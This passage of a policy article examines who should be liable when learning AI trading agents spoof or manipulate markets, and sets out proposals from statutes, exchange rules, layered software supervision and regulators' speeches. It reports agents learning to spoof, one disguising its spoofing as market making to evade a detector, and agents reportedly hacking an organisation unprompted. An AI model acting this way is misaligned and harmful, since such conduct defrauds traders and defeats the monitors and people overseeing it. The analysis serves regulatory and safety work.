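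Byrd's simulation illustrates what strict liability might do. The traders who read the order book lost about $7 million a day, while the spoofing agent gained about $62,000. If a firm had to repay those losses whenever a regulator caught it, a 1% chance of being caught would cost it an average of $70,000 a day, more than the agent gained. However, if the firm failed to notice the spoofing for a year of 250 trading days, it would owe $1.75 billion. Many firms couldn't pay that, so Yadav's concern about bankruptcy would apply after all. Other traders gained most of what these traders lost, so a court might well decide that the harm to the market as a whole was much smaller.

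### A duty to take reasonable steps

In December 2023, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act. According to Rauterberg, the bill would make anyone who deploys an AI liable for its violations of US securities law, whatever they intended, unless they "took reasonable steps to prevent such acts". Rauterberg points out that this exception turns strict liability into something close to negligence.

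Unlike in ordinary negligence, the firm would normally have to prove it was careful. That suits learned agents, because the firm has the training records, the test results and the agent itself. A developer who never tested for spoofing would have no defence under the FAIRR Act, but under an intent-based rule, not knowing that the agent spoofs can protect them.

The bill has two gaps. It would amend securities law, so it wouldn't change the futures ban on spoofing. It would also remove the requirement of a guilty state of mind without defining manipulation. Without its words about purpose, for example, Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act would cover almost every large investor whose trades move a price. A reasonable-steps duty therefore needs a definition of manipulation based on conduct.

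Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar conclusion about AI in general in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They would judge the people who use AI by objective standards such as reasonable care, because otherwise a person could avoid a law that requires intent by giving the work to software that has none. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a trading agent that learns, but European testing rules give courts a starting point, and a regulator could add specific steps, such as testing the agent in a market that reacts to its orders.

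Yavar Bathaee proposed in 2018 that liability should depend on how autonomous and transparent the AI is. The usual intent rules would apply when AI only helps a person decide. When it acts on its own, courts would consider how well people can understand it, what limits they set on it and how closely they monitored it. Considering autonomy is sensible, but transparency is a poor guide to the danger of manipulation. The agent's freedom to place and cancel large orders matters more, because an opaque model that only forecasts prices can't spoof, while a simple trading policy that anyone can read may do so repeatedly.

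In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph Hall asks whether anything can substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. He was responding to a cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents hacked another organisation without human instruction, which shows that agents can cause real-world harm that nobody asked for. But hacking is easier to recognise than spoofing, because breaking into a computer is usually wrong whatever the reason, while cancelling an order is usually legitimate.

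### Who could have prevented it?

Several parties might share responsibility for an agent that spoofs, and each could have prevented different things.

| Party | What it can do | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Choose the reward and test the agent | The user's other contracts |
| Firm that runs the agent | Limit, monitor and switch off the agent | How an outside supplier trained it |
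| Broker | Block a client's orders | What the client does through other brokers |
| Exchange | Reconstruct all trading on its own market | Contracts and trading elsewhere |

The firm that runs the agent should usually answer for it first. It keeps the profits, knows its own contracts and can switch the agent off. Suppose a supplier sells an agent that doesn't manipulate prices, but the buyer retrains it with a reward that includes the payoff from a large contract tied to the closing price, and the agent learns to manipulate that price. Only the buyer could have prevented this. If the supplier had instead hidden test results that showed spoofing, the buyer should be able to recover the penalty from the supplier. The buyer should still pay it first, because otherwise any firm could escape responsibility by buying its agents from somebody else.

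Within the firm, regulators may hold senior staff responsible. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports a 2024 speech in which Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading went wrong. That gives at least one person a strong reason to ask what the agent has learned. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they see the test results and have the authority to stop the agent.

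Brokers and exchanges can act as gatekeepers because most traders need them to reach the market. Rauterberg thinks this makes trading much easier to regulate in advance than social media posts about shares. But some of the largest trading firms connect to exchanges directly.

Yadav would make exchanges strictly liable for certain losses that a disruptive trader can't pay. Exchanges see trouble first, know each trader's history and can halt trading. Liability would also give them a reason to be strict with their busiest traders, whose fees encourage leniency. Yadav would limit this liability to disruptions that involve the mechanics of the market, rather than extend it to all manipulation.

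Yadav proposes that exchanges pay into a shared "market disruption fund" to make sure victims are compensated. Victims would claim from the fund, which would then try to recover the money from the trader. Because one exchange's carelessness would drain the fund for all of them, exchanges would have a reason to press each other to be careful.

Yadav concedes that exchanges would raise their fees to cover the cost, and that traders would probably pass the increase on to investors. Careful exchanges would also subsidise careless ones unless contributions depended on past claims. Exchange liability is reasonable for spoofing on a single exchange, which has the whole sequence of orders. It makes much less sense for benchmark manipulation, because the exchange may never see the contract that makes the trades worthwhile.

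### Making sham orders less profitable

Market rules can also discourage manipulation without anyone having to assign blame. Since sending orders costs traders very little, an exchange could charge for each message. Such a charge would work particularly well on learning agents because, unlike a legal penalty, it goes straight into the reward.

A flat charge per message would hurt market makers more than spoofers. Suppose the exchange charges one cent per message. The spoofer in the earlier example sends three messages, so it pays three cents to gain one dollar. The market maker in the calculation based on Khomyn and Putniņš's model sends 22 messages per trade, so it pays 22 cents per trade. If it earns half of a one-cent spread on 100 shares, it makes 50 cents before the charge and 28 cents after.

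Charging by size doesn't solve this. At one hundredth of a cent per cancelled share, the spoofer pays 15 cents for its order of 1,500 shares, while a market maker that replaces a 100-share quote 22 times pays 22 cents. A better charge would target the same cancellations as the one-second block described earlier, though an agent might evade it the same way, by waiting.

A *batch auction* collects orders for a short time and then trades them together, instead of matching each as it arrives. Yadav cites a proposal by Budish and colleagues to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, and another study that puts the best interval between trades at 0.2 to 0.9 seconds. If the exchange kept orders hidden until each auction, a spoofer couldn't display a large bid and withdraw it before the auction. The Korea Exchange's experience with its disclosure rule suggests that such changes can reduce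 sham orders.

Auctions wouldn't stop manipulation by real trades. A trader with a large contract tied to the auction price could still overpay in that auction, which is close to what India's regulator alleged in its August 2026 closing-auction case. If the exchange published unfilled orders between auctions, a spoofer could also leave a large bid, priced slightly too low to trade, for others to see.

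*Speed bumps*, which delay orders by a fraction of a second, can hinder or help spoofers, depending on whether they delay cancellations or new orders. Delaying cancellations works like a minimum time in the book and has the same drawback for honest market makers. Delaying only new orders makes it easier for market makers to cancel before someone trades against their quotes, but it helps spoofers in the same way.

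Yadav favours slowing trading only at risky moments, such as just before major announcements or during volatile periods. This could contain a crash, but traders might move to similar securities that the limit doesn't cover. Yadav accepts that slower trading wouldn't prevent wash trades or collusion.

### Supervising agents with other software

*The Agentic Regulator*, a December 2025 paper by Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, proposes that layers of software supervise trading agents continuously:

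1. Controls beside each agent check its behaviour, block it within milliseconds if necessary and keep a permanent record.
2. The firm's own system combines data from all its agents.
3. Software run by regulators looks for patterns across many firms and can send them compulsory updates to their controls.
4. Independent auditors check the system from outside.

Spoofing is the paper's main example. A detector like Byrd's could run alongside each agent and discourage it from spoofing. The firm's system could detect agents that spoof together while each sends only orders that look innocent. The regulator's software could look for the same patterns across firms and for effects on volatility, and alert a human investigator if they continued.

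The model mentioned earlier, which learned to disguise its spoofing as market making, eventually had to switch to genuine market making when a detector was trained alongside it. This is encouraging evidence for the first layer, but the example combines separate experiments, and nobody has shown that the whole system works.

No person can review a decision in a few milliseconds, so a false alarm might stop an honest market maker from cancelling its bid just as bad news arrives. Anonymising the data would protect firms' secrets but could prevent the regulator from noticing that one trader had displayed orders through one firm and sold through another. The designers would use varied and duplicate components so that a single fault doesn't disable the system, but components trained on the same examples of spoofing may still miss the same new strategy.

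The framework would be most useful as a guide to what a firm must do under a reasonable-steps rule. A firm that had no control running alongside its agent and never examined its agents' orders together would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps. The framework doesn't decide who is liable if every layer misses the manipulation.

### Would honest market makers quote less?

All these proposals face the objection that rules without intent would make markets worse for ordinary investors. The argument has four premises:

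1. An intent-free rule would sometimes punish honest market makers.
2. Market makers would respond by offering fewer shares or widening their spreads.
3. Other firms wouldn't fill the gap, so trading would become more expensive.
4. This cost would be greater than the benefit of less manipulation.

The first premise is reasonably well supported if the rule is crude, because honest market making already sets off false alarms in surveillance software. But an alert isn't a penalty, and a firm could answer it by showing that its orders would have been worth placing even if nobody had seen them. EU and UK civil rules already apply without proof of intent, and market makers still operate there, so such rules don't make the business impossible, though this doesn't show how much they burden it.

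The second premise is plausible, because a firm that expects penalties will treat them as a cost of quoting. But it rests on reasoning about incentives, not on direct measurement of how market makers respond to liability that doesn't require proof of intent. Their response would probably depend on how clear the rule was, since a firm that knows which tests will protect it has less reason to withdraw than one that has to guess.

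Evidence for the third premise is indirect. Yadav cites a study by Albert Menkveld in which spreads fell by almost 50% after a large high-frequency trader arrived on an exchange, so losing such a firm could make trading more expensive. But the study concerned one firm's arrival, and if a firm left because of a new rule, its competitors might take over much of its business. Trading conditions also deteriorated quickly when many fast traders withdrew during the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A sudden retreat in a crisis, however, is quite different from a gradual response to a legal change.

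The fourth premise has the least support, because manipulation can widen spreads too. In the Canadian data that Brogaard and colleagues studied, successful spoofing coincided with wider effective spreads. A rule that stopped a lot of spoofing and rarely punished honest firms might therefore make trading cheaper. An exchange could test this by introducing a cancellation rule for a random half of its stocks and comparing their spreads and displayed volume with those of the other half.

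The objection is therefore a good argument against punishing cancellations as such, and a weak one against every rule that leaves out intent.

### Smaller penalties and easier proof

According to Rauterberg, people who study the subject generally want regulators to rely less on severe punishments that require strong proof, and more on supervision and smaller penalties for harmful trading that shows no malice. An example with invented figures shows how this would reduce the damage from mistakes.

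| | Honest market maker | Firm whose agent spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a penalty, severe rule | 0.1% | 5% |
| Average yearly cost with a $100 million fine | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Yearly chance of a penalty, mild rule | 2% | 40% |
| Average yearly cost with a $1 million fine | $20,000 | $400,000 |

The mild rule punishes the honest firm twenty times as often but costs it only a fifth as much. It also deters spoofing that earns $300,000 a year, because the average fine is larger than the gain, but not spoofing that earns $1 million a year. Regulators would therefore still need heavier penalties for large or deliberate schemes.

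Keeping both rules could let a deliberate manipulator settle for the small fine and avoid an investigation into intent. Yadav warns that firms know far more about their algorithms than regulators do, and can use this to bargain for a lesser charge. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the firm to hand over its messages, training records and a working copy of the agent before any settlement.

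Even when the fine is small, a public finding of "market manipulation" can also do a firm a lot of damage, since clients may leave. Regulators could call the lesser offence a failure to control an agent, which would be more accurate when nobody had planned the trades.

### Official positions in 2026

British officials have moved towards thinking AI agents may need their own rules, though mainly because they fear market crashes. Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to keep a human involved in every action an agent takes, and said better governance and accountability rules "may be needed".

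In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Phoebe Seers of Reuters described this as a potential shift, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were enough. The speech was fairly tentative. Breeden said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* that Breeden also wanted a human to be responsible for each model.

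The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate how agents might copy each other. Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide "kill switch" and of adding public policy goals to agents' objectives. A kill switch could limit a crash, but it wouldn't help with an agent that makes a few cents at a time from sham orders in a calm market. Changing the objective is more relevant to that problem, since Byrd reduced spoofing by changing the reward.

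Jonathan Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech the Bank of England dates to 11 November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing traders. Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

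The FCA has paid more attention to market abuse. Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's head, said in October that AI had magnified the risk of such abuse. So far the FCA has mostly responded with closer supervision, such as its 2025 review of firms' algorithm testing. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* describes the FCA's plans to use AI to analyse firms' activities and intervene sooner. This approach makes more sense in the UK than in the United States, because British civil rules already let the FCA act without proving intent.

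US law has the larger gap, but the CFTC's announced AI work concerns detecting manipulation and doesn't change what the agency must prove. Davis Polk describes a five-part series by Joseph Hall on the strain that AI agents put on securities law, starting with what Congress could learn from its experience with cryptocurrency. The FAIRR Act lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, so its supporters would need a new bill to remove the scienter requirement.
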